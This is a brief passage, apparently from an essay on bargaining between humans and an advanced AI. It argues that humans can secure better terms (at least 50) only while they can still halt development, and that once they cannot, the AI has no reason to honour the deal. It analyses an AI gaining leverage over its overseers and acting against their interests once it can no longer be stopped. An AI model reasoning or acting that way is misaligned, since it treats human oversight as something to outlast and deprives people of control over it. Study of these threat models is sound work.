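The terms of such an arrangement also depend on when humans set it up. While they can still halt development, they can refuse anything that leaves them with less than 50. Once they no longer can, they can count on only 30, and the AI has no reason to make a deposit.
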